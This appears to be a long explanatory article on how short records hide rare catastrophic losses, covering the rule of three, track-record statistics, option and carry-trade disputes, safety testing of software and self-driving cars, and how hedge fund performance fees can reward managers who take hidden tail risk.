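| Keep the top half | No skew, but frequent large wins and losses | Negative skew, if most ordinary gains fall above the line |
| Keep the top one | Most positive skew | Positive skew in a large pool with enough long shots |
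| Pass a threshold | Negative skew for those near it, positive for those well above or below | Negative skew if ordinary gains pass, positive if only a big win does |

The two columns differ most when the chooser keeps the top half. In a fixed pool of 50 insurance sellers and 50 ticket holders, sellers take almost all of the top 50 places, since nearly every seller has made a gain and nearly every ticket holder has lost a little. If ticket holders could switch to selling insurance, there would soon be more sellers than places. Each seller would then need a slightly bigger gain than the others to be sure of a place, and would have to accept a higher chance of ruin to get it. In a very large contest, this continues until half of the sellers lose everything in each period, which would be visible even in a short record.

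## How long must a record be to show a rare ruin?

In the 1970s, bank deposits in Mexico paid much more interest than comparable deposits in the United States. The Mexican government had held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for more than twenty years, so the extra interest seemed to carry no risk. An investor could change dollars into pesos, collect the higher interest and change the money back at the same rate. The economist Milton Friedman reasoned that the gap in interest rates reflected a fear of devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell 46%.

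Economists generally credit Friedman with the term *peso problem*, though its origin is uncertain. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) uses it for cases in which a healthy market looks flawed because prices allow for an outcome very different from present conditions. In *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* (1980), Krasker argued that the standard tests of a currency market's efficiency aren't always valid when there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate.

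Twenty years without a devaluation may be too few to show that a deposit is profitable on average. Suppose the interest gap was 4 percentage points a year (an invented figure) and a devaluation would cost the depositor 46%. The deposit would break even if the yearly chance of devaluation was 4/(4 + 46), or 8%. With that yearly chance, there would be a 19% chance of no devaluation in twenty years. An investor would have needed 36 years without one to rule out an 8% yearly chance at the usual 95% standard.

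### The rule of three

The same calculation works for any strategy whose chance of ruin, *p*, is the same in every period. The chance of *n* clean periods in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians treat a clean record as evidence against any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest *p* that passes this test is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

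After 36 months without a ruin, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of ruin is 8% a month. Three good years are therefore compatible with a strategy that fails about once a year.

The two-outcome strategy, which gains *g* in an ordinary period and loses *L* in a bad one, breaks even when *p* equals *g*/(*g* + *L*). A clean record rules out a losing strategy only if 3/*n* is below that figure, so the record must last about 3(1 + *L*/*g*) periods. If the strategy gains 1% a month and can lose everything, that is about 300 months, or 25 years. The table gives exact figures.

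| Loss, as a multiple of the ordinary gain | Break-even chance of loss per period | Clean periods needed for one strategy | Clean periods needed for the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 32 | 56 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 152 | 268 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 302 | 533 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 601 | 1,063 |

The last column adjusts for choosing among several strategies. If ten strategies each only break even, there is a 40% chance that at least one reaches 302 clean months, so an investor who picks one with a clean record needs a stricter test. Dividing the 5% error rate by ten raises the requirement to 533 months, or 44 years. Each further tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 231 months.

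Breaking even is also a low standard. To show that the 1% strategy beats a safe rival earning 0.5% a month, the investor must rule out a monthly chance of ruin above 0.5%, which takes about 604 months without ruin.

A strategy can fail such a test and still be worth owning. One that gains 1% a month with a 0.5% chance of ruin has a true mean of about +0.5%, but it has only a 22% chance of reaching 302 clean months. If the chance of ruin is 0.1%, the chance of reaching 302 months rises to 74%. An investor who insists on a 25-year clean record will therefore reject many profitable strategies along with the bad ones.

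The probability that a strategy is safe if it passes the test also depends on what else is in the pool, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Among the 100 funds described earlier, a fund still averaging 1% after 30 years was almost certainly ruinous, so the investor should have been suspicious of a long clean record.

### The minimum track record length

Most investors look at the Sharpe ratio rather than the number of clean months, and three years is a short time even for measuring a Sharpe ratio. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulates three-year records of strategies that all have a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility. Some of these records end with a loss. For strategies that bet on calm markets, the fall that one record in ten exceeds is about a third larger than for a benchmark strategy whose returns follow a bell curve.

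Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record must be before an investor can trust its Sharpe ratio. Their *minimum track record length* is the number of periods needed to conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that the true ratio is above some benchmark:

1 + [1 − *γ*₃*SR* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*SR*²/4] × [*Z*/(*SR* − *SR**)]²

*SR* is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, and *SR** is the benchmark. *Z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. *γ*₃ is the skewness, and *γ*₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skew and high kurtosis both make the estimated ratio less reliable, so the record must be longer.

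Suppose a fund reports monthly returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, and an investor wants to know that the true ratio is above 1. According to *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017), this takes 3.24 years of returns if they follow a normal distribution, and 4.99 years if they have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In López de Prado's hedge fund data for 2000 to 2011, an index of "relative value" funds, which bet on price gaps between related securities, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63. An index of "macro" funds, which bet on broad economic trends, had a ratio of 1.32. But it took 4.1 years of data to show that the macro index's true ratio was above 0.5, and 7.6 years to show the same for the relative value index. The data covered the 2008 financial crisis, so the calculation included those bad months.

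The formula takes the skewness and kurtosis from the same record as the average, so it fails when that record doesn't include the rare loss. For example, a fund might have ordinary months that follow a bell curve with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%, and a 1% chance each month of losing everything. Its true mean is −0.01% a month, its true skewness about −9.3 and its true kurtosis about 91. In a typical record without the loss, the skewness is near 0, the kurtosis near 3 and the monthly Sharpe ratio near 0.5. By the formula, 14 months of such returns are enough to conclude that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, although it is slightly below.

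Knowing the true skewness and kurtosis would raise the investor's required record only to about 123 months, far short of 302, because the average and standard deviation would still come from the clean months.

The record gives no warning before the loss. If this fund were wiped out in month 37, its average monthly return would drop from about 1% to −1.7%, and its skewness from about zero to −5.7. *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note* (Deng, Dulaney and McCann, 2012) gives an example in which 39 months are enough, but it assumes that the features of the record stay roughly constant, and a hidden ruin tail breaks that assumption.

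Later refinements still depend on the sample. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adds a correction for picking the best of many strategies, much like the adjustment for ten candidates above. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard bell-curve approximation for the Sharpe ratio's error holds only under a restriction on the returns, which is roughly that estimates of their variance improve at the usual rate as data accumulate. The formula is still useful for strategies whose bad months are moderately rare and have already occurred several times.

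### Two disputes over market records

Even with decades of data, professional researchers have trouble telling a good strategy from a lucky one. A put option on a stock index pays its owner if the index ends below a set level. In *Understanding Index Option Returns*, Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2007) collected 215 months of prices for S&P 500 options, from August 1987 to June 2005. Buyers of puts that paid out only after a fall of more than 6% lost an average of 57% of their money each month to the sellers.

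Earlier researchers tested whether such losses could be due to chance, found this extremely unlikely, and in many cases concluded that the options were overpriced. Broadie and colleagues objected to using an average return of zero as the benchmark. Put buyers should expect to lose money, because they are betting against an index that tends to rise. A fair test therefore compares their actual losses with what they would lose if the options were correctly priced.

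The researchers simulated 25,000 alternative histories, each 215 months long, and priced the options with standard models. Under the Black-Scholes model, which assumes constant volatility and no jumps, average losses were at least as large as the real ones in 8% of histories. When they let volatility vary, the share rose to 24%. Nearly 18 years of data were therefore not enough to distinguish the sellers' actual profits from those they would have made at model prices.

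The average also depended heavily on a few months. Starting the record in January 1988, after the October 1987 crash, increases the buyers' average monthly loss from 57% to 65%. Between October 2000 and February 2003, when share prices fell, buyers gained an average of 67% a month.

Broadie and colleagues simulated new histories from a model instead of reshuffling the observed months. Reshuffling, another common way to measure uncertainty, can't produce an event that isn't in the record. Their method depends on the model, though, and their failure to find overpricing is weaker than evidence that prices were fair. Selling both a put and a call (an option that pays if the index rises) remained unusually profitable under the simplest models. To explain those profits, they had to add something such as a peso problem, extra payment for the risk of jumps, or uncertainty about the models' inputs.

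The second dispute concerns the *carry trade*, in which an investor borrows a currency with a low interest rate and lends one with a high rate. This is the same strategy as the Mexican deposit, but spread over many currencies. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues found in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (2008) that a portfolio of up to 20 currencies earned an average of 4.8% a year from 1976 to 2009. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.91, compared with 0.37 for American shares.

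One test of the peso explanation compared the ordinary carry trade with a hedged version that used currency options to cap the loss from any large move. For six currencies between 1987 and 2009, the ordinary trade earned 2.96% a year and the hedged one 1.58%. Insurance therefore cost nearly half the profit, which is consistent with the profit being payment for the risk of a rare event that hadn't yet happened.

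We can also use the two returns to estimate how bad that event would be. If prices are fair, each trade's ordinary gains have to make up for its loss in the rare event. The unhedged trade earned about twice as much as the hedged one, so its loss should be about twice as large. The options limited the hedged loss to about 1% in a month, and after adjusting for risk, Burnside and colleagues put the unhedged loss at 2.2%. Estimates from other data were 3.9% and 4.4%.

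These losses are surprisingly small. The broader portfolio had already lost 8.9% in March 1991. Burnside and colleagues conclude that the rare event matters mainly because it comes when investors badly need money, as they might in an economic disaster. Their main estimate is that investors value a dollar at such a time about 93 times as highly as in normal times. A separate calculation from the stock market gave 68 times, and the difference was not statistically significant.

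The paper assumes that the rare event never occurred in its 268 months of options data, which is reasonable. It takes a chance of 0.14% a month from a study of economic disasters in 24 countries over more than a century, and at that rate a record of this length would contain no such event 68% of the time. The paper also tries 1.11% a month, at which the record would be clean only 5% of the time. This higher rate matches the rule of three, since 3/268 is about 1.1%, and it lowers the estimated value of a dollar in the rare event to 12 times normal.

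Burnside and colleagues acknowledge that their method can always produce some value that fits the observed profits, which is why the stock market check matters. The estimated loss is also an average over possible rare events, so a much larger loss with a very low probability is still possible. Even a modest loss can ruin an investor who borrows enough. A fund with positions worth twenty times its capital would lose 44% of it if the trade lost 2.2%.

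### Reliable software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to prove that safety-critical systems almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software whose failure could kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A typical target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

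One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails rarely and independently, they will almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish this independence by testing, because measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. Experiments had also found that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

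*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

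Later work has softened these conclusions, but the arithmetic still holds. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao et al., 2019) points out that the calculation ignores everything known before the test begins. Strong evidence from a car's design can reduce the miles required, but the conclusion then depends on the quality of that evidence.

Commercial fleets have also become much larger than 100 test cars. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with human benchmarks and found substantially fewer injury crashes. That distance is about a fifth of the 275 million miles, though Waymo's cars have driven much farther since. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be compared much sooner, and they are useful evidence about deaths if both have similar causes. An options seller's small monthly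 gains aren't evidence about the chance of ruin, because they look the same whether that chance is 0.1% or 3%.

### When a longer record helps

The rule of three assumes that the chance of ruin stays the same. A fund can change its manager, its strategy or the amount it borrows, and a car can receive new software. If only the last five years of a 25-year clean record resemble current conditions, the upper bound on the monthly chance of ruin is 4.9%, not 1%. The Mexican peg's record of stability had the same weakness, because it depended on a policy the government could drop.

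Pooling several records is quicker than waiting for a longer one, but it works only if the failures are independent. A hundred similar funds observed for 36 months provide 3,600 fund-months of data. If none of them fails and their failures are independent, the upper bound on the monthly chance of ruin is about 0.08%. If a single market crash would ruin them all, the hundred funds provide no more evidence about that crash than one fund does, and the bound is about 8%. Funds that sell the same kind of insurance are probably closer to the second case.

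Someone also has to risk ruin while the record accumulates. An investor who buys a break-even fund and holds it until it has 302 clean months has a 95% chance of losing everything first. An investor who only watches the fund avoids that loss, but other investors' money is still at stake, and few people can postpone a decision for 25 years. The same delay limits how much deferring pay over long horizons can achieve. Developers of trained policies can shorten the wait by running many test episodes, if the tests include the conditions that cause ruin.

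Waiting for a longer record is most practical when the loss is moderate. Ruling out a loss that is ten times the ordinary gain and occurs at the break-even rate takes 32 months without such a loss, so an ordinary three-year record is long enough for a single strategy. If the loss is a hundred times the ordinary gain, three years is only about an eighth of the time required.

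## How do performance fees pay managers to hide tail risk?

An investor may have to watch a fund for 25 years to rule out that a rare ruin makes its strategy a losing one, but the fund's manager collects fees every year. If the fund collapses, the manager usually keeps the fees from the good years. A strategy that is worthless to investors can therefore be profitable for the manager. The fee formula, the new money that arrives after good returns, and the manager's freedom to close a failed fund and open another all contribute to this.

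### The usual contract

Hedge funds typically charge two fees. The *management fee* is a fixed percentage of the money in the fund, whatever the results. The *incentive fee*, or performance fee, is a share of any return above a benchmark, such as the interest on government bonds. The traditional rates are 2% and 20%, known as "two and twenty". Average rates have since fallen to 1.32% and 15.74%, according to the data firm HFR in *Hedge Fund Launches Fell to an Estimated 100 in the Second Quarter* (2026).

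Most contracts also have a *high-water mark*, which means the manager earns an incentive fee only when a share's value rises above its previous peak (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, *High Water Marks*, 1998). If a share falls from $120 to $90 and climbs back to $115, the manager earns no incentive fee on the $25 recovery.

Performance fees are a form of *convex compensation*, meaning pay that rises with gains but does not fall equally with losses. A manager who beats the benchmark by $20 million receives $4 million but pays nothing back after falling short by the same amount.

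Convex pay rewards volatility, whether the rare outcome is a large loss or a large gain. Suppose the benchmark is zero and three managers, each with $100 million, all have a true mean return of zero. The first never gains or loses and earns no incentive fee. The second gains 11.1% with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses everything. The third loses 11.1% with probability 0.9 and otherwise doubles the money. The second and third managers each expect an incentive fee of $2 million in the first year. Over a single year, then, the fee formula gives a manager no reason to prefer a small chance of ruin to a small chance of doubling the money.

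Over several years, the high-water mark makes rare ruin pay the manager more than the long shot. The long-shot manager usually starts with losses and has to recover them before earning an incentive fee. The manager who risks ruin sets a new high every year until the crash, which ends the fund and leaves no losses to earn back. Over five years, expected incentive fees are about $10 million for rare ruin and $8 million for the long shot, leaving aside management fees and the effect of fees on the fund's size. Without the high-water mark, both would be $10 million.

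### How Oz earns $19 million

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit such a contract. An invented manager, Oz, opens a fund with $100 million, charges a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10% a year.

Oz sells options on an event that has a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a fair price is $100,000. Oz keeps enough money in the fund to pay every buyer in full. The original $100 million plus the sale proceeds covers about 111 options, and Oz puts the full amount, about $111 million, into Treasury bills paying 4%.

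The event has a 10% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Oz takes 2% as a management fee and 2.3% as an incentive fee (20% of the 11.5 points above the Treasury rate), leaving investors with a gain of 11.2%. If the event happens, the option buyers collect $111 million and only the year's interest of about $4.5 million remains, but Oz still takes the management fee.

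The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9^5, or 59%. Oz's expected fees over five years, allowing for a crash, are more than $19 million. If Oz held only Treasury bills and investors stayed, the management fee alone would bring in about $10 million, but they would have little reason to pay 2% a year for that.

The scheme earns investors about 4.4% a year on average before fees, nearly all of it interest, and the expected fees take about 4.1 points of that. Investors could have bought the Treasury bills themselves and kept the full 4%. At average 2026 fees, Oz would still expect to earn roughly $15 million over five years.

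Oz's scheme would be obvious to anyone who saw the fund's positions. Foster and Young chose it because it is easy to analyze, and they think more complicated versions would be hard to detect even in a detailed audit. They cite economist Andrew Lo's example of a manager who sells put options that pay out only if the American stock market falls by more than about 7% within one to three months. Doubling the bet after each loss can produce a similar record.

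A manager can take hidden tail risk without being a fraud. Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know they have no skill, from unskilled managers who believe they have it. The fees make the same strategies attractive to both, and the investors' losses are the same.

### Any good record can be faked

Foster and Young generalize the example into a theorem. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_*T* be a fund's results over *T* periods, each expressed as a multiple of the benchmark. A year that beats the benchmark by 3% has *x* = 1.03. For any such series in which every *x* is at least 1, a manager with no skill can produce exactly the same series with probability

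1/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*_*T*).

The proof repeats Oz's trade with the odds adjusted to the target. Suppose the fund holds *w* at the start of a period and the manager wants to multiply it by *x*. The manager sells options that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*, at a fair price of 1 − 1/*x* dollars each. To cover *c* options, the fund needs *c* dollars, which come from its existing money and the sales:

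*w* + (1 − 1/*x*)*c* = *c*, so *c* = *xw*.

The fund holds *xw* dollars, which it invests in the benchmark. With probability 1/*x*, the options expire worthless and the fund beats the benchmark by exactly the target. Otherwise, the option buyers take all the fund's assets. The manager repeats the trade each period, so the probability that the fund survives every period is the product of the probabilities for each one. If the benchmark moves, as a stock index does, the manager sells options on the index itself, and the same result holds.

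The table gives the chance that an imitator gets through without a crash.

| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes a 3% excess return for ten years can expect to earn at least 74% of the fees that a skilled manager would earn by delivering it. As a share of each fund's expected earnings before fees, the imitator's pay is at least as high as the skilled manager's.

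A good record is weak evidence of skill to someone who sees only returns. Suppose one manager in ten can beat the benchmark by 3% every year, and the other nine imitate that record by taking hidden tail risk. After ten years, all the skilled managers and 74% of the imitators have the same record, so a manager with that record has a 13% chance of being skilled, up from 10% at the start. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 174 years. Beating the benchmark by 20% a year is harder to fake, and ten years of it would raise the chance of skill to 41%.

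More frequent reports don't help investors detect an imitator. One who matches a skilled manager's returns every day is as likely to survive the year as one who reports only once, because the total growth is the same. At the usual 5% standard, an investor can reject imitation only when the fund has grown to 20 times what the benchmark would have produced. At 1% a month above the benchmark, that takes 302 months, the same as the figure from the rule of three for a break-even strategy.

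The theorem assumes that the manager can sell the options at a fair price and that investors can't see the positions. If buyers pay more than the expected payout, as buyers of stock index puts have done, the imitator does even better. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes that no pay scheme, even one with postponed bonuses or clawbacks (rules that make managers return past pay), can separate skilled from unskilled managers unless investors see the managers' positions and strategies as well as their returns.

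In 2007, they warned that imitators might flood the industry and destroy investors' confidence, much as a used-car market can collapse when buyers can't tell good cars from bad. That hasn't happened, and HFR put the industry's capital at a record $5.63 trillion in mid-2026. This may be because investors have information about managers beyond their returns, or because they haven't noticed the problem.

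### New money after good returns

Oz's fees depend on the size of the fund as well as its return. After three clean years, the original $100 million has grown to about $138 million, and another clean year would bring Oz about $6 million in fees. If the record has attracted enough new investors to raise the fund to $500 million, the fees for that year would be about $21.5 million.

Inflows can encourage hidden ruin even without a convex fee. In *Gambling for Dollars*, Bernhardt and Nosal (2013) model managers who receive a fixed share of their fund's value at the end of each period, so gains and losses affect their pay equally. Managers know their own ability, meaning the highest average return they can achieve, and can choose any distribution of returns whose average doesn't exceed it. Investors see only the returns and invest for the next period only if the last return reached a cutoff.

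Suppose a manager needs a return of at least 6% to stay in business but can earn only 2% on average. As in the rank-based contests described earlier, a narrow miss is no better than a total loss, so the manager's best strategy is to return exactly 6% as often as possible and lose everything the rest of the time. If *q* is the chance of success, then 1.06*q* = 1.02, so *q* is 96.2% and the chance of ruin is 3.8%. For a manager who can earn nothing on average, the chance of ruin is 5.7%. A manager who can earn 6% or more on average has no need to gamble.

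The investors in this model are rational and understand what weak managers are doing. They still use a cutoff because weak managers miss it more often, which raises the average quality of those who remain. As average quality rises, investors lower the cutoff, so the remaining weak managers need less risk to reach it. The model lets managers choose almost any distribution of returns. That assumption is generous, but Foster and Young's options show how a manager could come close to meeting it.

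Long shots and strategies that risk rare ruin also differ more in the inflows they attract than in the fees they earn under the formula. This is because a modest cutoff like this one favors rare ruin, as in the earlier comparison of insurance sellers and ticket holders.

### Closing one fund and opening another

A high-water mark is supposed to make managers recover past losses before they earn another incentive fee. After a 30% loss, for example, a fund has to gain about 43% first. Investors who stay effectively hold a credit, because they don't pay a second fee on gains that only return the fund to its old peak.

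The credit disappears if the fund closes. The manager can open a new fund, whose high-water mark starts at its opening value, and earn an incentive fee on its first gain. Foster and Young suggest that Oz might do this under another name the year after a crash. Bernhardt and Nosal note that a high-water mark need not restrain a manager who can close the fund after a large loss.

A manager whose fund has failed has to find investors willing to overlook the failure before starting another. HFR estimated that 70 hedge funds closed and 100 opened in the second quarter of 2026, but we can't tell from these totals how many managers closed one fund and opened another.

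### What investors actually paid

The three channels had a measurable effect on fees. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) studied nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016, including funds that had stopped reporting, and estimated each fund's fees from its published returns and contract terms. The average contractual incentive fee was 19.0%, but investors paid 49.6% of their total profits in incentive fees, or $113.3 billion out of $228.2 billion. With management fees included, investors kept about 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above a risk-free rate.

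The table adds the causes one at a time.

| Cause of the difference | Incentive fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|
| Contractual rate | 19.0% |
| Losing funds' losses don't reduce winning funds' fees | 34.5% |
| Investors withdraw money after losses | 42.9% |
| Funds close after losses | 48.3% |
| Money still invested in funds that have lost earlier gains | 49.6% |

The first and largest increase comes from holding several funds. If one fund gains $20 million and another loses $10 million, the investor has made a net $10 million but owes the first manager $4 million, or 40% of that gain. In 2008, the funds in the study lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees.

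Withdrawals and closures raise the effective fee rate because they make losses permanent. Suppose a fund gains $20 million, pays its manager $4 million, then loses $15 million and closes. Its lifetime profit before fees is $5 million, of which the manager has received 80%. Withdrawals by investors added 8.4 points to the rate, and closures by managers added 5.4. In both cases, investors lost their credit against future fees when it was worth the most.

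In a revised version of the paper, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021) report that hedge funds with negative lifetime profits still earned incentive fees of about 0.8% of their assets a year. Funds that made about 4% a year for investors before fees kept about half of it as incentive fees, while those that made more than 8% kept about a quarter. In a sample of roughly 3,000 private equity funds, which usually also charge 20%, the effective incentive fee rate was about 22%.

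The study shows that incentive fees were largely one-sided in practice, despite high-water marks. About 60% of the gains on which investors paid fees were later offset by losses. This doesn't prove that managers were hiding a risk of ruin. Honest funds with ordinary good and bad years would also push the effective fee rate above 20%, and about half of the increase arises because investors can't offset one fund's losses against another's gains.

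Estimates for the whole industry are less reliable. Zawya's *Hedge funds have charged almost 2trln in fees since 1969 says LCH* reports that LCH Investments, which invests in hedge funds, estimates that fees of all kinds have taken about half of the industry's gains. According to Connect Money, LCH's chairman said this share rose largely because management fees grew from about 10% of gains to about 30%. That leaves about 20% for incentive fees, far less than Ben-David and colleagues found. RealClearMarkets' *Did Hedge Funds 'Steal' Half Their Investors' Money?* (2025) objects that few hedge funds publish their results and that even defining the industry is hard. Ben-David and colleagues also warn that practitioners often apply the contractual rate to an industry-wide average return, which omits fees on gains that were cancelled by other losses.

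### Does a long career make managers careful?

*High-water marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) concludes that convex pay encourages risk seeking only in combination with a limited horizon. It considers a manager with a high-water mark and no fixed end date. Even if this manager cares only about expected pay, the best plan is to keep a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in safe ones.

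The reason is that a loss today delays or destroys future fees. A high-water mark works like a series of options. Each time the fund reaches a new high, the manager collects on one option and receives another with a higher target. A manager who expects many more of these options has a lot to lose. *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks* similarly finds that risk-averse managers with long horizons also keep a constant portfolio.

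Even a fixed end date doesn't always lead managers to take more risk. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) studies a risk-averse manager whose pay is a single option on the fund's value. If the fund has lost nearly everything, the manager takes enormous risks because they have almost nothing left to lose. In other situations, they may take less risk than they would with their own money, and giving them more options reduces the risk further.

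A rough calculation shows how a long career can discourage a manager from using Oz's scheme. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year on $100 million and earns $2.6 million annually. Selling Oz's options for one year would add about $2 million in expected incentive fees but bring a 10% chance of losing the fund. If the manager has ten more years of fees ahead, worth $26 million before growth and discounting, the expected loss is $2.6 million, which is more than the scheme adds. With only five years ahead, the expected loss falls to $1.3 million and the scheme becomes profitable.

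The other two channels weaken this restraint. If the manager could open a new fund half the size after a crash, the crash would cost half as much, and the scheme would be profitable even with ten years ahead. Inflows after a good year would add to the gain. A manager without skill has less to lose, because investors would not stay long for the returns that manager could earn honestly.

*Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (Drechsler 2010) adds some of these conditions to Panageas and Westerfield's model. The manager loses the job if the fund falls too far below its peak, and then receives an outside payoff, such as the value of starting another fund. If that payoff is low, the management fee is high, or investors dismiss managers after fairly small losses, the manager cuts risk as losses grow. Otherwise, the manager gambles to get back to the peak. If losses lead investors to withdraw money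 faster, the manager takes more risk after losses but less when the fund is near its peak. The published version (Drechsler 2014) finds that the option to walk away increases risk taking, even though in many cases the manager would never use it.

These models don't fully answer Foster and Young. Drechsler's manager chooses how much to invest in one risky asset whose price moves without sudden jumps, and can cut the position as losses mount. Oz can't do this, because the whole loss arrives at once. Panageas and Westerfield also show that a manager may choose moderate volatility, but their manager only divides the fund between a standard portfolio and a safe asset, and can't sell insurance against rare events. The prospect of a long career should still discourage a manager from risking ruin, but only if ruin would end that career and the manager can reasonably expect a long one without taking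 the risk.

### How large the incentives are

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026), which covers 18,583 mutual funds in Europe and offshore centers from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,573 charged one-sided performance fees. The paper measures two incentives separately. The direct incentive is the extra performance fee from a better return now, and the indirect incentive is the extra fee income over the fund's life from managing more money.

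For funds whose fees depended on beating a market benchmark, each extra dollar of return earned managers 8.5 cents in performance fees and 20.2 cents in later fees, assuming that investors stay for ten years. For funds that had to beat only a fixed hurdle, as many hedge funds do, the figures were 5.8 and 24.5 cents. A good year therefore earned managers two to four times as much in later fees as in immediate performance fees. *The economics of hedge funds* also finds that management fees make up most of hedge fund managers' pay, even when the model allows for inflows and restarts.

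The same data give some support to the argument about long careers. Among the benchmark funds, managers with stronger direct incentives later took more risk. A one-standard-deviation increase in the direct incentive raised fund-specific risk by 0.065 standard deviations where future fees mattered least and by 0.005 where they mattered most. The effect is small, and Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino didn't find it among the funds with fixed hurdles. They also measured volatility, which a hidden tail barely affects until the loss occurs. The prospect of future fees could make a manager avoid visible swings but still find selling rare-event insurance attractive, because a clean record attracts money.

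American mutual funds can't use these one-sided fees. If they charge for performance, the law requires a *fulcrum fee*, which falls after poor returns by as much as it rises after good ones. But in September 2026, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting advisers to mutual funds and other regulated funds charge a share of gains, arguing that this would give ordinary investors more access to private markets. Green (2026) reports in *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal* that the limit would be 20% of net gains. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) would also require regulated funds to disclose separately all the performance-based pay their advisers receive.

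## What do the records of real funds show?

A large part of the hedge fund industry earns returns with negative skew, much as an option seller does. This would happen if investors picked funds by their past averages and fees rewarded managers for hiding risk. It would also happen if funds were openly selling insurance at a fair price. The records don't easily separate these explanations, partly because they leave out many of the funds that failed.

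### A simulated fund with no losing year

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated its record by applying a simple rule to real market prices from 1992 to 1999. The fund regularly sold put options that pay out only if the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by more than about 7%, which is the strategy that Foster and Young cite.

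| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

On the blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton points out that the strategy would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion, with a gain in every calendar year. He advises against investing in a fund when all one knows about it is that it has had a decade of exceptional returns.

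The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt. But it gained 27% in October and 22.8% in November, and ended the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken 1998 as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

The fund's first trade shows how close it was to ruin. In December 1991, with $10 million of capital and the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts for about $1.06 million. It would owe $230,000 for each point the index was below 360 at the March expiry, so a fall of 19%, to about 312, would have used up the sale proceeds and all the capital. The S&P 500 had fallen by more than 20% in a day in October 1987, about four years before the record began.

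Lo thinks most sophisticated investors would recognize this trick, so he also describes a second fund that sells no options. It trades shares in 500 companies with borrowed money, buying more of each when its price falls and selling when it rises, in amounts that reproduce the results of having sold a put. In one week of his example, a share price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Someone reading the fund's positions would probably conclude that the manager buys shares he considers underpriced.

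### Do real hedge funds behave like put sellers?

Lo's funds show only that such records are possible. He also measured how real hedge fund indices responded to rising and falling markets, separately, from January 1996 to November 1999. An index of funds that buy shares in emerging markets gained about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost about 1.49% for each 1% fall. An index of funds that trade options tended to lose money whether the market rose or fell, as someone who sells both puts and calls would.

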